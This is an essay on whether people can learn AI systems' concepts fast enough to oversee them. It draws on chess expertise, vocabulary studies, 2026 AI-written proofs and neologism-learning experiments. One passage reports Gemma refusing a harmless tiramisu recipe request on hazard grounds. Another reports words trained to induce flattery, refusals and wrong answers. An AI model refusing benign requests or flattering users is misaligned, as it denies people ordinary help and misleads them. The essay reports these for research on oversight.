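Simon and Chase estimated that a master has spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours on chess, and that nobody becomes a grandmaster without about ten years of intense commitment. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, surveyed Argentinian players to check the first figure. The 34 players whose progress they could trace to master level had practised for an average of 11,053 hours before reaching it. The fastest needed 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, and some players had put in more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. The players estimated their own hours, often many years later, so some of this variation may be error. The ten-year rule also has exceptions, such as Magnus Carlsen, who hardly played until he was eight and was a grandmaster at 13.

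Memorising small patterns seems to take little of a master's practice time. In the simulations, storing a new chunk is assumed to take about eight seconds. At that speed, 300,000 chunks would take 667 hours, or 6% of the average master's practice. But if a template takes two hours, 3,000 templates would take 6,000 hours, more than half of the total. These figures rest on assumptions about memory, not measurements of how people practise, but they suggest that learning the larger structures, the templates, takes most of the time.

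#### How much practice explains

Psychologists agree that experts need practice but disagree about how much of the difference in people's performance it explains. In 1993 K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported that the best violinists at a music academy had practised alone for thousands of hours more than the less accomplished ones. The researchers argued that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance.

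Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) dispute this in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, drawing on an earlier analysis of 88 studies. In that analysis, practice explained 14% of the variance in performance, a standard measure of how much people differ. It explained 24% for games, 23% for music, 5% for education and 1% for professions.

Ericsson and Harwell (2019) reply in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that many of those studies counted the wrong activities. Ericsson defined deliberate practice as exercises that a qualified teacher designs for one student, with a clear goal, immediate feedback and repeated attempts. After excluding studies that did not meet their criteria for practice and performance, Ericsson and Harwell found that practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurement. Hambrick and colleagues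 respond that Ericsson has changed his definition and rejected studies he once cited in support, including some of his own. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violinist study with stricter methods and did not replicate its main finding.

Even the highest of these estimates leaves more than a third of the variance unexplained, so a fixed number of training hours would not guarantee a competent overseer. Professional performance is hard to measure, so the 1% figure for professions may be less relevant than it seems. For example, Ericsson and Harwell mention a study of expert teachers that had no objective measure of how well they taught.

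Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed data on 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and chess players. Compared with people just below them, world-class performers had practised their own discipline less, had spent more time on other disciplines when young, and had improved more slowly at first. This suggests that choosing the trainee overseers who progress fastest at first could exclude some who would eventually do best. It doesn't show that an overseer could manage with little practice, because everyone in the comparison had trained a great deal.

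Starting age may matter too. In Gobet and Campitelli's sample, 24% of players who took up chess seriously by the age of 12 reached international level, against 2% of those who started later. Early starters still had higher ratings after Gobet and Campitelli adjusted for hours of practice. But children who take chess seriously may have more talent for it, and about half of the late starters reached a good national standard. Even so, adults who have to learn a machine's concepts may learn them more slowly than young players learn chess.

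### Words as a second yardstick

Adults keep learning words. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, tested more than 220,000 people online. In each session, a participant saw 67 English words mixed with 33 invented ones and marked those they knew. The researchers lowered participants' scores for marking invented words.

The typical 20-year-old American knew 42,000 dictionary words, counting "walk" and "walked" as one, and the typical 60-year-old knew 48,200. Many dictionary words are variations on others, so Brysbaert and colleagues also counted word families, which treat "help", "helpless" and "helplessly" as a single item. The typical 20-year-old knew 11,100 word families, and the typical 60-year-old knew 13,400.

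The table converts these totals to daily rates, assuming that word learning starts at age two, a chess master takes ten years to learn the game, and "several thousand" templates means 3,000.

| What is counted | Number learned | Years | Number per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess chunks, high estimate | 300,000 | 10 | 82 |
| Chess chunks, low estimate | 50,000 | 10 | 14 |
| Chess templates | 3,000 | 10 | 0.8 |
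| Dictionary words, ages 2 to 20 | 42,000 | 18 | 6.4 |
| Word families, ages 2 to 20 | 11,100 | 18 | 1.7 |
| Dictionary words, ages 20 to 60 | 6,200 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Word families, ages 20 to 60 | 2,300 | 40 | 0.16 |

The highest rate is about 500 times the lowest, mostly because the units differ. Someone who knows what a castled king is has one concept, but may store it as many chunks, one for each arrangement of pieces and squares. Word families are probably closest to concepts as people usually think of them, but they are also a poor match. A participant could mark a word they had only seen somewhere, which would inflate the number of concepts learned. The test also misses concepts that have no word.

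The adult rates are probably too low for someone in training. Brysbaert and colleagues left many specialist terms off their list, so a medical student could learn thousands of new words without affecting her score. They also compared people of different ages instead of following the same people for 40 years. *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* compares age groups in the same way and finds that the gains shrink with age. Between the ages of 20 and 30, scores rise by 3.8 percentage points, or about 1,550 words. Between 60 and 70, they rise by 0.6 points, or about 245 words, which is one word every 15 days.

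### Concepts that experts cannot put into words

Chase and Simon say that chess masters take in a position so quickly, and probably with so little awareness of how they do it, that they can't describe the process accurately. Ericsson and Harwell point out that experts can think aloud while they plan and evaluate what they do. Both can be right, because a player may be able to explain why a move works without knowing what made her notice it.

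An overseer might be able to learn a machine's concept without words, since the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles improved without being given any names or descriptions. But a person who can predict what a machine will do may only be imitating it.

Suppose a network diagnoses a disease from scans, using a feature that nobody can describe. A radiologist studies thousands of scans together with the network's scores, until she can predict the score at a glance. If a fault later makes the network give a strange score, she will notice. But suppose the feature responds partly to the scanner model, because hospitals with the sickest patients happen to own a particular one. The radiologist will have learned to respond to the scanner too, so she will approve the network's mistakes when the scanner misleads it.

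Hospitals could find this out by comparing her judgements with what later happened to the patients, instead of with the network's scores. They could also show her scans of the same patient from two different machines. Gobet and Simon tested chess players in a similar way, using mirror images of chess positions. The masters scored lower on these, which showed that some of their knowledge depended on familiar squares.

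If the radiologist passes such tests, the concept belongs to the human vocabulary even though she can't describe it. A system that uses the concept is legible to her, but she still can't give a patient her reasons. If another trained radiologist disagrees with her about a scan, they have no argument to examine and can only compare their records on other cases. A concept she can't put into words may therefore be enough to check one kind of decision, but is harder to use in an audit that several people have to discuss.

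### The burden of knowledge

A community can know far more than any of its members. Brysbaert and colleagues describe an analysis of a large English dictionary that found about 208,000 distinct words after excluding names and duplicates. The typical 20-year-old knows about a fifth as many. A community's vocabulary can grow without anyone learning faster, as long as different people learn different things.

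The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005) that this division has become steadily more necessary. He calls the problem a knowledge burden. If knowledge accumulates as technology advances, each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly. More specialised researchers can do less alone, so they have to work in teams.

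Suppose a field has 10,000 concepts and a student can learn 1,000 a year, so she needs ten years to learn them all. If the field grows by 3% a year, it doubles in about 24 years. A student who starts then must either study for 20 years or learn half the field and find a colleague who knows the other half.

Jones derived six predictions from a model of this process, and data on individual inventors were consistent with all six. The model also fits the longer doctorates and increased collaboration that other researchers had noticed in universities. Jones concludes that the burden will slow long-run economic growth.

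Trends like these can have several causes. *against the burden of knowledge*, a LessWrong post, discusses why society gets less progress from each unit of research effort than it used to. New ideas might meet more obstacles on the way to becoming products, or scientific institutions might waste their extra money. This objection is stronger against Jones's explanation for slow growth than against his claim that researchers increasingly specialise. But longer doctorates could also have other causes, such as a shortage of academic jobs.

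The burden also doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of discoveries. Reformulations such as calculus make old discoveries quicker to learn, and students don't need to learn most abandoned theories. In the invented example, if better textbooks and notation let students learn 3% more each year, training would stay at ten years. Jones's evidence suggests that such improvements have not kept up so far, at least among inventors.

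### One overseer or a group

The size of the human vocabulary depends on who has to understand the system. A doctor who has ten minutes to decide about a patient can use only the concepts she already knows. A company that audits a system before releasing it can bring in a team for several months. The team's vocabulary includes every concept that any member knows, so the best system legible to the team performs at least as well as the best one legible to any single member.

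A team that knows every concept in a system may still not understand how those concepts work together. Suppose a system recommends a drug for a patient with weak kidneys and a slow heartbeat. The drug is safe for patients with either condition alone but dangerous for patients with both. A kidney specialist and a heart specialist each check the part of the decision they understand and approve it, and the patient is harmed.

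Such gaps could be common. Suppose a system uses 30 concepts and each person has time to learn ten. Three specialists who learn different concepts cover all 30. But 30 concepts form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, and each specialist knows both concepts in only 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 of them. Together the three cover 135 pairs. In the other 300, or 69%, no single specialist knows both concepts.

Covering every pair would take at least 12 people instead of three. Each concept has 29 possible partners, and a person who knows it can know only nine of them, so at least four people must learn each concept. Counting a concept once for each person who learns it, the team must learn at least 30 × 4 = 120 concepts, at ten per person. Decisions that combine three or more concepts would need even more overlap.

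A real system will combine only some pairs of concepts in ways that matter, so developers could find those pairs and train some overseers in both concepts. Specialists can also discuss their findings, as hospital teams do, though this works best when they can explain their concepts to one another. A radiologist who has learned to recognize a feature she can't describe can tell the heart specialist that it is present, but not how it might affect a treatment.

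One overseer could probably keep up with a narrow system. Over ten years, she would learn about 600 concepts at the rate adults learn word families, or about 6,000 at the rate children and teenagers do. At the adult rate, a doctor would need a little over two years to learn the 135 concepts that Stammer and colleagues' skin-lesion model needed to reach 90% of its final accuracy, provided they were no harder than ordinary words. Concepts that conflict with what she already believes would take longer.

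The concepts of a general-purpose system would be much harder for one person to learn. Steerling-8B formed about 100,000 concepts of its own. If each were as large as a word family, learning them all at the childhood rate would take about 160 years. If each were as small as a chess chunk, it would take little more than three years at the rate implied by the highest estimate for masters. Many of the concepts may be familiar or useless, which would shorten either time.

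A thousand specialists, each learning different word-sized concepts at the slower adult rate, could together learn all 100,000 in less than two years. Each would know about 100 concepts, and for 99.9% of the possible pairs, no specialist would know both. A group could therefore learn a general system's concepts fairly quickly, but checking how the system uses them together would require much more time or a good way of choosing which combinations to study.

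## AI-written proofs and how fast mathematicians understand them

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results faster than mathematicians could read the proofs. The proofs and people's responses to them have dates, so mathematics offers the clearest comparison so far of how fast machines discover things and how fast people understand them.

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n, staying below roughly n^(1+ε) for every ε above zero. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) of these pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes this as the first historically significant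 proof by an AI model.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that most of the results came from a single prompt.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on one line, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of computer code, but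 no readable paper. According to the note, a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but he later called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true length as 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count the famous problems solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, people solved about three a year, none of them with AI. Pagel counts 13 in 2026, all solved with AI, although one is a proposed theory in physics rather than a theorem.

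### Checking a proof and understanding it

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files compiled on the day of release, and that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

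Nobody had to know how the proof works to do any of this. A much smaller theorem shows the difference. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². To check this for every n, a computer confirms that it holds for n = 1 and that adding the next odd number always gives the next square:

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

A person can follow this algebra without seeing why squares appear. With an n by n square of tiles, adding n tiles along one side, n along an adjacent side and one in the corner makes the next larger square. Both arguments prove the theorem, but the tile argument also gives the reader an idea she can use elsewhere, for example to work out how many blocks it takes to enlarge a cube in the same way (3n² + 3n + 1).

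The Fields medallist William Thurston thought that mathematicians exist to produce ideas of this kind. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes him: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." By this standard, Alpöge's proof has so far contributed little.

Still, a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Pagel points out that mathematicians have spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". All those results now hold without the "if". Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, shares Thurston's priorities but adds that merely knowing a statement is true can have enormous value.

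DeMillo and Lipton are more hostile to machine proofs and call the October release "industrial pollution". In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to believe a theorem only after a community has read, criticised and absorbed its proof, and that limited human attention controls how fast this happens. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the first claim, because experts declared full confidence in 17 million lines that no human had read. But attention may still limit understanding, and the computer check relied on people who had already examined the formal statement.

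A computer check can also fail to cover the argument that people read. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis and colleagues about OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof, which the computer checked, does not correspond to the written one.

### Cohn's "technical debt"

Technical debt is software engineers' term for the extra work that a shortcut leaves for later. The mathematician Henry Cohn's *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (September 2026) applies the term to proofs.

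Cohn first claims that people can't separate useful answers from understanding. Someone who doesn't understand a subject often asks the wrong question, so a correct answer to it may not help her. He then argues that nobody gains deep understanding passively. A good teacher or book can guide a student, but she still has to question the ideas and reconstruct them for herself.

Writing up a discovery in a useful form takes a great deal of work, and other mathematicians need even more effort to master it, so discoveries do not spread automatically after publication. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, Cohn says, it has had less influence than one would hope because the wider community has not been able to understand it fully.

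Cohn thinks mathematicians publish lists of open problems to invite others to explore promising areas. In return, whoever solves a problem helps others understand the solution and poses new problems. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and he thinks he gained from her success because it opened up new work for him.

AI models disrupt this exchange, in Cohn's view, because they solve problems much better than they explain the solutions. He calls much of their output "math slop" because it is badly motivated and cluttered with needless calculation, though it may be correct and is sometimes full of important new ideas. Working through it is slow and unpleasant, and mathematicians get less credit for explaining a discovery than for making one. The company that releases such a proof already has its answer and leaves other people to explain it.

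People can reduce this debt by studying, just as they can reduce the backlog of unlearned machine concepts. But the debt consists of unexplained proofs, which may contain no new concepts. Cohn's claim about passive learning matters more for the speed of human learning. If every learner has to rebuild an idea for herself, better explanations can shorten that work but never remove it. Cohn doesn't estimate how long the rebuilding takes. His example of Mochizuki also shows that people could write proofs nobody else could absorb long before AI did.

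### From a proof to a textbook

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, divides mathematicians' work on a proof into five stages: finding it, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having the community digest and accept it, and building it into the standard theory of the field. AI has sped up the first two stages most. Tao predicts "proof indigestion", in which results pile up in front of each later stage.

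Suppose AI systems produce 300 proofs a month, computers can check all of them, and mathematicians can write readable versions of 20. The number of unexplained proofs then grows by 280 a month, and faster checking would not reduce it.

Tao thinks the last stage is the slowest and the most valuable. It involves finding the right proof of a result rather than the first one, stating the result at the right level of generality, and connecting it to related results. He expects AI to help least here, because mathematicians have to agree on the outcome. He bases this on experience rather than measurements, and AI tools might still speed up the drafting. Tao would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

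On 11 September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They say that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because people could rarely do it without developing new ideas. They say AI companies now treat solutions as a goal, and often announce them too quickly for anyone to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. The medallists fear that mass production of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground", but they also say that AI could enhance and speed up real mathematical study. *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) reports that almost five thousand mathematicians had signed the declaration by 13 September.

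The signatures show how many mathematicians are worried, but they don't measure how much understanding has been lost. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, takes a different position in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the aim is to increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries.

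An early solution might, however, slow understanding. In a post on 3 September, Tao (2026) gave the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, which was still open at the time. The answer would matter little to weather forecasters, who already know how well their models work. Tao worried that an AI-generated proof could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Bessis recalls doing something similar himself when he announced a theorem at the bottom of a slide without writing up the proof. He believes this removed any incentive for others to write it up.

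In November, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had digested them in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The first, about the Euler equations for fluids without friction, has a readable proof. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations, has a paper with a broadly clear strategy, but it needs a proper rewrite. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it exists only as code. Alpöge worked on all three and used AI heavily each time, so AI use doesn't explain the ranking.

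Human effort after the discovery probably explains part of it. Tao (2026) reported in September that Alpöge and his co-author Tristan Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking arguments for an earlier result on fluids, which came partly from AI. Buckmaster then explained some of the key ideas to Tao by telephone. The Riemann proof also has a human author whom others can question, but Tao still expects mathematicians to take some time to digest it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects this to take years.

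### How quickly people used the unit-distance proof

Mathematicians understood the unit-distance proof much faster. Erdős's construction used a square grid. If neighbouring points are 1 apart, a point well inside the grid has four others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances of 5 into 1. Some larger distances give even more points, but the number grows very slowly.

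OpenAI's model replaced the whole numbers behind the grid with richer number systems called number fields. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that this produces fewer unit distances as a quantity called the root discriminant rises. The proof therefore uses an infinite series of larger and larger fields whose root discriminants stay bounded. Number theorists had known of such series since the 1960s, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

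*Remarks*, which nine mathematicians published alongside OpenAI's announcement, gives a shorter, simpler and somewhat more general proof. One of the nine, Will Sawin, worked out a specific exponent in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 27 May 2026) gives Sawin's exponent as 1.014114. The best known upper bound on the exponent is 4/3, so the problem remains far from settled.

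Within about a week, four mathematicians had used related techniques on another of Erdős's conjectures. The conjecture is that adding and multiplying pairs of numbers from any set must produce many different sums or many different products. The set 1, 2, 3, 4 gives seven different sums and nine different products, while 1, 2, 4, 8 gives ten sums and seven products. Quanta Magazine reports that the four found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than Erdős expected. The version for whole numbers is still open.

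*Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) and *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) cite several other responses, which supply some of the dates below.

| Date | What mathematicians did | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Published a simplified proof | 0 |
| 23 May | Answered a question online about the best exponent | 3 |
| About 27 May | Disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers | About 7 |
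| 31 May | Posted an explanation linking the two problems (Bloom) | 11 |
| 3 July | Posted a "digestion" of the constructions (Tao) | 44 |

The zero in the first row understates the work, because the nine mathematicians must have seen the proof before its release. Still, applying a method to a different problem is good evidence of learning.

Fast reuse of a method is weaker evidence that mathematicians understand it when AI supplies the ideas. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* also builds on number fields, but credits its decisive new idea entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model. If AI systems do more of the follow-up work, a method could spread through the literature with little human understanding.

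#### No general measurement of the delay

Nobody seems to have measured how long people usually take to explain or reuse an AI-written proof. The unit-distance case was probably one of the faster ones, because the problem was famous and leading experts had time to prepare. If each of the 372 problems in the October release needed nine experts, there would be 3,348 assignments to fill, although one person could take several and many of the results may not deserve the effort.

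A fair measurement would also have to include proofs that nobody has explained yet, because leaving them out would make human learning look faster than it is. Suppose ten proofs are released, and 60 days later people have explained two of them, each after 30 days. The average delay for those two is 30 days, but the median delay for all ten is more than 60.

### Mathematicians who work faster with AI

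Some mathematicians report large gains from AI but still insist on understanding what they publish. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, used an AI model for a full day on routine work that would previously have taken weeks. Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős's problems in his spare time, told Quanta Magazine that many ideas in his recent papers came from AI. He studies, simplifies and generalises them, and says his final versions are easier to read than the model's. Idrissi also uses AI a great deal, but he would not consider a problem finished if a model solved it and he didn't understand why the answer was true.

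The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI raises productivity by around 50%, even though it often does in minutes what used to take hours. The need to understand the mathematics limits the gain, but dynomight thinks people could work a lot faster and still understand it. For example, if understanding took a fifth of the time on a project and AI did everything else instantly, a mathematician would finish five times as fast. To go even faster, she would have to understand things faster or understand less.

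These are personal estimates from people who chose to use the tools, and their habits may be unusual. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that people increasingly post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. The Decoder reports that Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, fears a future in which the literature has grown enormously and no community of people really understands it.

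Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, is more hopeful. In Howlett (2026), *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt imagines a library that contains every possible proof. He says mathematicians would be excited and get straight to work, because their job would still be to understand things.

### Whether AI proofs can become easier to understand

AI-written proofs might be hard to read simply because nobody has tidied them up. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, compares them to badly organised software. His doctoral research in the 1980s explored how a program could recognise common patterns in other programs and replace them with references to a shared library. He suggests doing the same with proofs, using definitions mathematicians already know and stating repeated arguments only once.

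If a proof repeats a 40-line argument 500 times, the repetition takes 20,000 lines. Stating the argument once and citing it in one line each time would take 540. Savings on this scale may be possible. *Beyond the Library* (2026) compares two formal versions of the unit-distance proof that rely on the same outside results. One has 14,831 lines and the other about 33,000, so the length of the code is a poor measure of how difficult the ideas are. Landymore reports that Alpöge bets most of his Riemann proof is unnecessary.

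A shortened proof can be harder to follow for a reader who doesn't know the definitions it relies on. If no familiar concept covers the repeated argument, she has to learn a new concept before she can understand the 540 lines. Tao also warns against too much polish. In a proof written by a person, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers where the difficulty is. AI can remove these signs and leave a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from.

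In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) wants authors to mark weak links, the steps that prevent the result from being stronger, and strong links, the steps other people could reuse. Today's long Lean proofs mix the main reasoning with routine support, so readers can't easily find either kind of link. Lehalle acknowledges that future AI assistants might extract the main reasoning from the code.

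The first reading aids for the Riemann proof still need much work. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* maps all 175,187 files and estimates which area of mathematics each belongs to, but its estimates match a language model's reading of the files only about half the time.

Asking a model to write differently may not be enough. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results cited in AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled human ones, and changing the prompt did not remove the difference. Human and AI proofs were more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs. However, citing different earlier results doesn't necessarily make a proof harder to follow.

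### Theorems and concepts

None of these difficulties shows that an AI-written proof contains a machine-only concept. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A proof that combines thousands of familiar concepts could be too long for anyone to absorb, and specialists who each know part of the material might struggle to see how it fits together. Pagel thinks the Riemann proof almost certainly also contains new techniques or new connections between fields, but says nobody knows where they are.

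Conversely, a new concept can matter a lot even when the proofs that use it are easy. Bessis describes one of his theorems, which took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was finding definitions that made it simple to state, and those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives an older example from algebra. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois soon showed how the symmetries among an equation's solutions determine whether such a formula exists. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, but Galois's concepts became fundamental throughout mathematics.

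The number of unexplained proofs therefore doesn't measure how many machine concepts mathematicians have yet to learn, since a hundred unread proofs might contain none and a single short one might contain a concept as important as Galois's. Letovsky's idea of compression suggests one way to look for such concepts. A definition new to mathematicians that greatly shortens many different proofs is probably a useful addition to the human vocabulary, though one that shortens only a single proof may be little more than an abbreviation.

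Mathematics also shows that people can sometimes benefit from machine-only concepts without learning them. Even if the Riemann proof depends on ideas that nobody yet understands, mathematicians can safely use the theorem, because Lean checks each step without requiring an explanation of the ideas behind it. They lose no accuracy by waiting to understand the proof. A hospital has no comparable way to prove that an opaque diagnosis is correct, so doctors who don't share the system's concepts have much less to rely on.

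## Ways to teach machine concepts to people faster

AI that produces proofs faster than mathematicians can read them might also help people learn faster. A single improvement in teaching would not be enough if discovery keeps accelerating. Suppose machines find 20 useful concepts a year and people learn 10. If AI made people learn four times as fast, they would learn 40 a year and the backlog would shrink. But if the machines' rate doubled every year, it would reach 40 after one year and 80 after two, and the backlog would grow again unless teaching also kept improving.

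Researchers have tested AI teaching on people mostly with ordinary school and university subjects, and have tested the methods designed for machine concepts mostly on other machines. The main exceptions are the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles and the ophthalmologists who learned to tell male from female eyes, but neither group could ask the system questions.

### Giving a machine's concept a name

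A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues proposed neologism learning, in which researchers invent a word and train only its embedding. Each training example pairs a request containing the new word with two responses, one that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts the embedding until the word makes the first kind of response more likely and the second less likely. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

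Two of their three experiments taught a human concept to Gemma, a Google language model. In the first, they replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma never met the length limits with "ensure", but often did with the new word. In the second, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even 100 tries gave it about a 20% chance. A new word that stood for varied responses greatly improved its chances.

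The third experiment went in the other direction, from machine to human. Gemma scored its own responses, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for "good" on the ones it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for an "extremely not good" one, a phrase that never appeared in training, it refused, saying the ingredients might be hazardous. A person could learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly. The effect was modest, as Gemma's average scores for the two kinds of response were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

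A new word lets people refer to a concept before they understand it. Researchers can use the word to request examples, combine it with ordinary words and discuss the results, much as Kepler wrote about his *vis motrix* before he knew what it was. They still have to work out the word's meaning from the examples.

Hewitt and colleagues think only some machine concepts deserve a word. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely apply, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. They also require the concept to lie in Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, just beyond what the learner can manage alone. The right words to introduce therefore depend on the learner as well as the network. A beginner who can't yet see why a chess sacrifice works would need easier concepts before learning AlphaZero's. Researchers who divide a network into components usually don't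 consider what people can learn, so many of those components may lie outside anyone's zone.

#### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method on seven simple concepts. For each concept, they trained a new word on 2,100 examples in a small version of Gemma and tested it on 100 new questions. They also asked Gemma for synonyms of the word and gave it a 12-question questionnaire about the word's meaning. Gemini, a stronger Google model, condensed the questionnaire answers into a description. To check a description or synonym, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way.

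The table gives each effect as a percentage of the difference between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. A figure above 100% means Gemma went further than the examples.

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
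| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, although nobody had trained Gemma to describe them. But this check measures how a description affects a machine, and a person may learn very little from a description that steers one. The most effective description was for wrong answers. It specified replies that were either enthusiastic and confused or brief and unhelpful, perhaps with random words and spelling mistakes. Few readers would guess from this that the concept was "incorrect". The description for the frequent use of "like", which anyone could explain in a sentence, recovered less than a third of the effect.

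Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that models, but not people, treat as synonyms. Gemma, for example, gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Such synonyms are a problem for people trying to learn from a model's descriptions, because the model may use a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense.

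Another experiment used a concept that people would find much harder to recognise. The researchers trained a word for responses to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a given reference response. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's responses qualified, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The researchers also trained words for short responses and responses with many numbers. When they asked for all three properties at once, the new words scored 0.48 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, and the examples scored 0.39. This is good evidence that a new word can convey a concept from one model to another, but nobody tested whether a person could learn the concept.

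The method also doesn't yet allow much of a conversation, because the model can read the new words but can't write them.

### A model that keeps track of the learner

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should explain themselves as a good teacher would, by noticing what a person has misunderstood and adjusting the explanation. In agentic interpretability, the model holds an extended conversation with a person, keeps track of what she knows and offers help she hasn't asked for, while she gets better at predicting the model's behavior.

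They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a concept under a new name, "super_chess_37", shows her examples and designs puzzles to find the gaps in her understanding. She can ask questions at any point.

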